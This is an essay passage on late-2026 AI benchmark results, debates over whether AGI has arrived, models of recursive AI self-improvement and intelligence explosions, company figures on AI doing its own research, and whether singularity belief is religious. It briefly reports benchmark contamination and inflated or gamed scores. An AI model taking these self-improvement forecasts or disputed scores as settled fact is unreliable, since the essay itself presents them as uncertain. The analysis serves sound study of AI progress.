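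ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
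| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Oddly, no effort also beat low effort in the Standard harness. Perhaps a model that does no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, so it loses less when the harness discards the rest.

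Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with other models in the same harness. Many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerated the improvement. But the 99.9% seems fairer for judging whether Astra can learn these games. Nobody would test a person by erasing her train of thought after every move, and the adapter gives the model no information about the rules. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

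Still, the adapter's summaries make up for the lack of lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5. What Astra learns in one game won't help it in the next unless someone gives it the notes.

The efficiency result is the most awkward for Chollet. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI.

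This counts strongly against the idea that LLMs only retrieve what they have memorised. It is weaker evidence that Astra generally learns as efficiently as people do, because it covers only experience within the game. It leaves out Astra's earlier training, and outsiders don't know how many puzzle games that included. People also bring years of practice at finding their way around and guessing what things are for, so it is hard to define an equal start. ARC Prize adds that its games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike much of life, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

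### How far can anyone trust the scores?

Landgrebe and Smith dismiss high benchmark scores, and one of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in published software. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

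Scores are too high when a model remembers the solution and too low when a faulty test rejects a correct one. The audit covered only problems that had been hard for a model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that was never public, leading models scored about 23% at its release, compared with over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the gap exists partly because the new problems are longer and harder.

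Landgrebe and Smith describe similar problems with other ways of testing language models. Some commercial models could guess the wrong options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the models had been trained on those questions. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, some companies privately tried out many versions of a model and published only the best score. When one LLM marks another's work, it tends to give longer answers higher marks. Landgrebe and Smith attribute much of this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

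They concede that a bad test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing. Their objection also has less force against ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to act in an unfamiliar game and can't just recall an answer. Practice on similar games may well have helped Astra, but then Astra would have applied that practice to different games, which Marcus says LLMs are bad at.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. OpenAI reports 98% for Astra. In between, Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but no plausible correction would explain such a large rise. The benchmark's more important limitation is that each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. Developers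 can use such problems to reward a model during training, which is harder to do for good management or tactful advice.

Results on office work are less even. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives November 2026 scores for AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest with 53.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 51.4%, while Astra scored 41.4%. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of using a computer, Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). It is therefore no longer safe to say that models can't use computers, but this figure also needs careful interpretation. Under some marking schemes, a system that gets nine-tenths of the way through every task could earn the same score as one that finishes nine tasks in ten, even though it would be of little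 use to an employer.

Newer models aren't always more dependable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it cleverer than before but less useful in many ways. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for high maintenance costs and for breakdowns when companies use it, but they add in a footnote that LLMs are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

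### Did developers refute the sceptics or take their advice?

Whether Astra counts against the method claim depends on the definition of an LLM. OpenAI credits it to years of research on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A sceptic can therefore say that developers conceded the point by adding what LLMs lacked. Chollet made a similar point about o3 in 2024, when he called it a genuine breakthrough and suggested that it worked by searching through possible chains of reasoning, which earlier LLMs had not done.

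This is a good reply to anyone who thought that predicting more and more text would be enough, but a weaker defence of the claim that LLMs are the wrong place to start. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights that text prediction has already produced, and the Provider Adapter manages the model's memory without planning its moves. If the resulting system can explore an unfamiliar game, work out the aim and reach it efficiently, then text prediction was a workable starting point for that kind of task, whatever else developers had to add.

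Marcus, though, thinks Astra proves him right. While playing, Astra described each game in its own shorthand, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for moving part of a mechanism. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI system builds them.

Marcus deserves credit for insisting that world models matter. But he had recommended hybrid systems, and ARC Prize says Astra made up its notation on the fly. An LLM that learns to write down symbols when it needs them supports his view that world models matter, but weakens his case for hybrids. Astra came closer to a hybrid in a separate experiment, where ARC Prize let it run its own code. For the maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding a route, combat and the patrols, then checked their predictions against what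 happened. Marcus says that outsiders don't know much about how Astra works, and that how robust its world models are is "THE key question". The maze is a grid with a few moving parts, which is much simpler than a hospital or a building site.

LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better, though there is now evidence against it too. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, where Astra scored 29.8%. It did better than most systems built specifically to control robots, and its skills extended to tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained on. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model can't learn to act in space. But simulated objects behave more predictably than real ones, and Fable 5.2 has learned from images as well as text.

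LeCun says that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet no car can drive itself in all conditions. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager with 20 hours' practice can't drive in all conditions either. The teenager also has 17 years' experience of moving around, but LeCun would say that this is the kind of learning LLMs lack.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In 2026 several people in the industry announced that the argument was over. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already said in the spring that AGI existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia. After Astra's launch he repeated the claim that AGI existed, without defining it. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026)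 notes that in the same post he mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia units that had trained the model, so the post also advertised Nvidia's products.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%" earlier in the year. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at the launch he said people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also quotes him as saying "I do think we're there", and notes that neither he nor Huang named a test or a threshold.

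OpenAI's charter sets a threshold for general intelligence based on economically valuable work. Scores on games and mathematics don't show that a system has reached it, and a best score of 53.9% on business workflows suggests that none has yet, at least without human help. Astra would need a lasting memory as well as good results on reasoning tests to meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

The sceptics' standards need the same scrutiny. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bet about ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Three days later he thought Astra might manage one or two. But few people could do the harder tasks, so a machine that fails at them might still be an AGI.

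In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He gave Fable 5.2 some unusual jobs, such as turning a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. It learned how to control the lights by reading the code of two other programs, and wrote six working games at the first attempt. Mollick concluded that the model was "almost" AGI. He found that its remaining weaknesses were no longer mainly the kind of simple errors and invented facts that Marcus had listed in 2025, but that they still left it well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, so a model could meet it without being AGI in the broader sense.

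The claims grew after 20 November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. Elon Musk declared that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk didn't say which model he meant, and that LeCun replied with his point about cars.

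Marcus argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. This is a good answer to Musk, since a superintelligence shouldn't need the help. It is a weaker argument that AGI hasn't arrived, because almost any educated adult would have needed far more help than Claude did. The proof doesn't show whether Claude matches people at other things. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that ability in mathematics and programming may not carry over very far to other tasks, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

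## Would human-level AI set off an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Whether he was right depends on how much each improvement helps with finding the next, and on how long the next one takes to find.

### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with separate premises. He uses "AI" for human-level machine intelligence, "AI+" for a machine smarter than the smartest person, and "AI++" for a machine as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

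1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise applies only if nothing gets in the way, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers thought that if no singularity came, it would more likely be because people didn't want one or actively prevented it than because it was technically impossible.

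For the step from AI to AI+, he argues that engineers will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving. They can usually improve a training algorithm, for example, with more data, more computing power or a better design. Parents also produce human-level intelligence, but they can't adjust the process to get a child far cleverer than anyone before.

The step from AI+ to AI++ needs the stronger assumption that a given proportional gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as intelligent as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every generation still improves on the last, but intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

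Chalmers supports his assumption by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their abilities was fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer. This is some evidence that small differences in intelligence can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that they would still matter as much after fifty rounds of improvement, when the easy discoveries have already been made.

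### Accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that technological progress as a whole speeds up because each stage provides the tools for the next, whether or not machines design other machines. His main evidence is the falling price of computation, which he traces through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its limits, but another had always taken over by then, so the price kept falling.

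In a 2001 essay he put this into equations and got a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The evidence for Kurzweil's "law" is good for computing and much weaker for technology in general. Airliners got faster for half a century, but they fly no faster today than in the 1960s. The "law" can't be used to predict which technologies will have successors. AI also needs more than cheaper computation. If Kurzweil's curve continues, it would provide better hardware for Good's machines, but an intelligence explosion could equally well happen on existing hardware, or fail to happen on much better hardware.

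### A simple growth model

The disagreement about feedback is easier to see with an equation. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI system, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = cIʳ.

Here *c* sets the initial pace and *r* says how much a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. Doubling I multiplies the rate of improvement by 2ʳ. If *c* is 0.5 a year, then after *t* years

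- r = 0.5 gives I = (1 + t/4)²
- r = 1 gives I = e^(t/2)
- r = 1.5 gives I = 1/(1 − t/4)².

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes about 14 months, the second 10 and the third 7. Doublings keep getting shorter at this rate, so infinitely many fit into four years. With r = 1, each doubling takes about 17 months. With r = 0.5, the first takes 20 months and the second 28, so growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

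After a year the three curves are almost the same, so it would be hard to tell from a year of noisy benchmark scores which one we were on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more detailed model, in which the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid even when the feedback is not self-amplifying.

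*r* can also change over time. Suppose it is 1.5 for two years, until I reaches 4, and then falls to 0.5 without any sudden change of pace. From then on I = t², so I is 16 at year 4 instead of infinite. Growth looks like an explosion for a while, but by year 10 I has fallen behind ordinary exponential growth. So *r* could be above 1 today without an explosion following.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the equation's infinity as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality at some earlier point. Hawkins is therefore right that self-improving machines would run into limits, but those limits alone don't rule out an explosion. A runaway that stopped at a thousand times the human level would still be the most important event in history, though a limit of only twice the human level would be less worrying.

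Ord also finds kinds of growth that the equation leaves out. For example, if dA/dt = A log A, a system that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and over a million after three. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

His other point is about generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. The equation assumes that improvements feed back instantly. If building and training a successor always takes at least three months, there are at most 16 generations in four years, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Reaching infinity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Whether it can shrink that much depends heavily on the kind of improvement the loop relies on, since a small change to a program may take minutes to test but a new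 chip factory takes years to build.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

In 2020, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The exponential growth described by Moore's law depended on the industry hiring more and more people. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

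This seems to settle the matter against an explosion. In a standard model that Jones had published in 1995, technology A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δLᵏA^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. (The usual symbol for *k* is λ.) If *k* is below 1, twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work. If *β* is above 0, ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, and growth relative to A slows down.

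But AI could change the number of researchers. Ord explains a model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI systems do all the research and A is their efficiency. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many of them, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation raises the exponent to 1 + *k* − *β*. Growth accelerates if *k* is greater than *β*, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

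By this standard, Bloom's figures for chips are surprisingly favorable to the idea of an explosion. Density doubled roughly 20 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while research effort doubled a little over four times, so each doubling of effort went with nearly five doublings of density. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers rose in proportion to chip density, and nothing else had slowed them, research effort would have grown much faster than the rising difficulty required.

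For AI software the comparison is closer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, meaning that training a model to a given standard takes a third as much computing power. They think research effort has roughly tripled every year too. The ratio of the two growth rates is then ln 3/ln 3, or 1, and above that progress would be faster than exponential if AI did all the research. Other estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 1.5 times to ten times, which give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1 with the same growth in effort. These estimates don't all measure quite the same thing, but their range includes both slowing and accelerating growth.

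Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in labour more than in intelligence, because it produces vast numbers of AI researchers no cleverer than the first ones. Defenders of Good's argument can reply that this makes the model conservative, since the researchers would presumably also work on making their successors cleverer. How much that would help is the least understood part of the problem.

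### Bottlenecks

All of this assumes that more research effort is enough. If some part of the work can't be sped up, it will eventually limit the speed of the whole. Suppose AI does 90% of a project 100 times faster and people do the rest as before. The project takes 0.9/100 + 0.1 of the original time, or about 11%, which makes it about nine times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than ten times faster. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, human code review has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic.

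Experiments may be a more stubborn obstacle. AI researchers usually don't know whether an idea works until they train a model with it, which takes a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that never directly became part of a product. Without more chips, a million new AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

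Cleverer researchers might get more from the same computing power by choosing more informative experiments, running them on smaller models and spotting failures sooner. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, though this would be expensive. They suggest that companies could at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

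Small experiments may not be enough, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, so some new methods pay off only when there is a lot of computing power to use them with. In an extreme version, if A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training, capability is

min(A, T) × T.

While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability. Once A passes T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation of Gundlach's result, that companies looked for methods that suited more chips because they were buying more every year. If they had stopped getting more chips, they might have found different methods.

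Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. If software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no amount of intelligence can more than double its speed. An AI good only at this sort of tuning would produce a spurt of progress and then run out of things to tune.

Better AI can ease these bottlenecks by earning more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. But this loop takes longer, because somebody has to build the factories and power stations, and people may object. Opposition from residents helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

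### Can intelligence grow inside a data centre?

In a 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion, Chollet argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a brain or program can't have it alone. A person who grows up without other people doesn't develop normal human abilities, and most of what the rest of us can do depends on books, tools and institutions that nobody could invent alone. He concluded that making the brain better would soon stop helping unless everything around it improved too. He added that civilisation has in effect been improving itself for centuries, and that its progress has been steady rather than explosive.

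In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence depended mostly on surroundings, a chimpanzee that grew up among people would turn out much like a person, and it doesn't. He also denied that civilisation is a good precedent, because people have improved their libraries and laboratories while their brains have stayed nearly the same. Good's argument is about what happens when the brains improve as well.

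Both have a point. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a better brain can make an enormous difference in the same surroundings, but humans needed tens of thousands of years of accumulated culture to develop science. Chollet's argument is a better reason to expect delay than to rule out an intelligence explosion. Unlike the first humans, an AI would also start with most of human culture already written down.

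*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) updates the worry for systems that do AI research. Reed accepts that AI may automate that research, but argues that getting good at solving problems requires a supply of problems, and that most of the world's problems can be discovered only by dealing with the world, which is slow and expensive. An AI confined to a data centre could become superb at improving its scores on coding tests and remain mediocre at running a hospital.

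Cunningham and colleagues include a version of this in their model by separating "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back into research, so they could improve rapidly without the broad ones. It is uncertain whether the broad abilities would then improve too. While working to raise benchmark scores, a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn efficiently from a few days on the job, which would make Reed's hospital much less of an obstacle.

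The economic evidence so far fits a narrow acceleration better than a broad one, if there is an acceleration at all. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, superintelligence is already here in some sense "and yet…the world remains much the same".

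### Thorstad's burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad brought together many of these doubts in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis he rejects is that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that such growth is an extraordinary thing to predict, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. He also argues that most growth processes slow down, and that Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom haven't given enough evidence to expect an exception. His reasons include ideas becoming harder to find, bottlenecks, physical limits, and cases where exponentially more computing power has produced only steady improvements in performance.

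Chess programs show diminishing returns to computing power. Each doubling of a program's speed has tended to add a similar number of rating points, so a steady rise in rating takes exponential growth in hardware. A writer for Princeton's CITP, a centre for technology policy, used the same comparison in a series of blog posts about the singularity. The writer, who had studied computational complexity, found it very plausible that designing machines would show similar diminishing returns, and thought this enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

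How quickly the returns diminish depends on the scale used to measure them. A chess rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, and steady growth in rating points is exponential growth in odds. Intelligence has no natural unit either, which makes phrases like "orders of magnitude more intelligent" hard to interpret. This is a problem for Thorstad's opponents as much as for Thorstad. An intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement speeds up AI research, which chess ratings don't measure.

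His demand for evidence seems right when somebody claims an explosion is certain, but the burden of proof may not fall only on one side. Until recently, every case of diminishing returns that economists studied involved human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly and who can't copy themselves. Someone who expects the old pattern to continue once that changes is also making an assumption. It would be better to measure the feedback, which people started trying to do in 2026.

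### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It rates each kind of work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work had reached AL5.

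These are Anthropic's own figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records, including Slack messages, and Anthropic acknowledges using its own models for the rating. Even so, 26% would be a remarkable change in six months.

Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress. The two results are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, overall progress would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other 74% should increase the speedup, but supervising agents takes time and experiments still need chips.

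Engineers' own estimates are much larger. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both estimates may be unreliable, because in a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them but still believed the tools had sped them up. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought its staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

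Other figures measure what goes into the research or how busy people are. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI presumably thinks the agents are worth the money, but that is also a judgment rather than a measurement.

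*When AI builds itself* compares research decisions made by Anthropic's models with those made by its staff, which tests judgment rather than output. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. If people's "taste" in choosing what to try next is one of the bottlenecks, it may not be a permanent one.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

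Cunningham and colleagues ask when the acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would go on speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and chips. In their model this happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is the ratio of 1 worked out above
- the increase in research effort from a small gain in AI capability
- the increase in capability from a small gain in algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5.

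They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, the threshold is a 15% gain in research effort for each extra point on the index.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If the engineers' fourfold gain by the end were real, each point would have been worth about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Passing the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have been worth only 4 or 5%.

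So the feedback was probably too weak over the period as a whole. But 9% is an average, and the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each was worth about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

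AI working alone has had less impressive results in independent tests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The models made only small contributions, whereas people had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement.

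Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to orchard robots that can pick the low fruit but can't reach the rest. The speedrun was a hard test in that respect, because people had already searched many times for easy improvements. But an intelligence explosion would require AI to keep finding harder improvements after it had already made the easier ones itself.

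The overall trend doesn't show an explosion either. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about as fast. Ordinary inputs can account for that. Using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5, tripling algorithmic efficiency each year adds about 7 points a year, and the usual four- or fivefold growth in training computing adds another 9 or 10. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam asked *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and argued that scores on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks had been flat.

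Naam's question works well against anyone who says the explosion has already begun, but less well against someone who expects it in two years, because the model's curves hardly differ at first. The opposite inference has the same problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because no flattening is visible yet, but a curve that will level off also looks exponential early on.

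Later that month Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and because many copies of an AI system can run at once, automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

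A thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress by less than a thousandfold. If *k* in Jones's model were 0.5, for example, research would initially go about 32 times faster, and bottlenecks could reduce that considerably. But a tenfold speed-up lasting a year would still produce a decade's worth of progress at the old rate, so the warning doesn't depend on endless acceleration, or even on *r* staying above 1 for long.

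The paper says only that an intelligence explosion could happen. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the signatories acted in a personal capacity and accept that limited hardware, diminishing returns or work that resists automation could slow or prevent one. Their evidence of how far automation has gone relies partly on the companies' own accounts, including Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's statement that its systems routinely do research tasks that would take staff days. They want governments to put auditors inside the companies and require regular reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are growing and where the research money goes. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much of the same data, because without it nobody outside the companies can tell whether the feedback has passed the threshold.

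## Is belief in the singularity a religion?

Nobody has measured the feedback well enough to say whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but some people are sure that a singularity is coming. Critics have long said that these believers take it on faith. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative". The science writer John Horgan (2025) says in *The Singularity Cult* that its followers are too smart to worship God, so they worship technology. In *Future of AI 5*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence describes the belief as "science expressing itself as religion". Whether the critics are right depends on which believers they mean and on what counts as a religion.

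### Defining religion by content or by function

A definition by content specifies what religious people believe in. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed belief in spiritual beings as the minimum definition of religion. By that standard, belief in the singularity is usually not a religion, because a superintelligent computer would be a physical object and Good's argument doesn't need anything supernatural. But a god may not have to be supernatural. A machine that knew vastly more than people and decided what happened to them would have some of the powers that believers ascribe to gods. Definitions by content also have trouble classifying forms of Buddhism in which gods hardly matter.

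Functional definitions identify religion by what it does for people, such as giving them meaning, a community or the hope of salvation. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2010) uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, easily fits this definition. Chidester uses the term "authentic fakes" for things that are fraudulent but still serve a real religious function, and Geraci applies it to transhumanists who expect to upload their minds into computers.

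Functional definitions of religion are very broad, though. Geraci (2024) writes in *Religion among Robots* that scholars have used ideas like Chidester's to find religious undercurrents in professional sport and in Coca-Cola's branding. If supporting a football club can be religious, saying that expecting a singularity can be too isn't very informative. Used this way, the label describes what a belief does for people and leaves open whether they have good reasons for it.

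### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Geraci compares in detail ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with modern books about AI and robotics. The ancient writings are 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, Paul's letters and the Book of Revelation. The modern books are mainly two by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near*. Geraci calls the outlook of the modern books "Apocalyptic AI".

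| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed world | Evil forces make good people suffer, and sin taints everyone | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die |
| An imminent break | God will soon defeat evil, as he has always planned | Technology will soon, and inevitably, produce machines far more intelligent than people |
| New bodies | People receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds into machines, and eventually need only virtual bodies |
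| A transformed world | God establishes a kingdom free of evil | Intelligence spreads through the universe and turns it into a vast thinking computer |

Moravec and Kurzweil even expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail. They think a person is a pattern in the brain, so an accurate enough copy would be as good as the original. Like Geraci, Kurzweil uses religious language, calling the work a "spiritual quest" and writing about the need for a new religion.

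The parallel with religion is weakest in what each sees as wrong with the world. Believers in the singularity want to overcome forgetting and death, which are not sins, and they don't require people to be good in order to upload their minds. Geraci and Robinson report the theologian Noreen Herzfeld's objection that advocates of this future are at odds with most of the promises of Christian transcendence. Paul, for example, expected God to raise the dead in new bodies, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil think a mind can eventually do without a physical body.

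Whether belief in the singularity looks like a religion also depends on which texts are compared. In a message that the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quotes in *Singularity*, Vinge reduced his claim to two points. He thought superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress it made would be harder to understand than any before. He added that this did not specify what the post-human world would be like. His version includes an imminent break, but no new bodies or kingdom. Good's self-improving machines have no counterpart in the ancient writings.

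Geraci also claims that Western beliefs about uploading and superintelligence come from apocalyptic ideas in the surrounding culture. He supports this with a comparison to Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced industrial robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. These examples suggest that religion affects how people think about robots. They are weaker evidence that the hope of uploading came from apocalyptic ideas, because people can want to live forever without being influenced by them.

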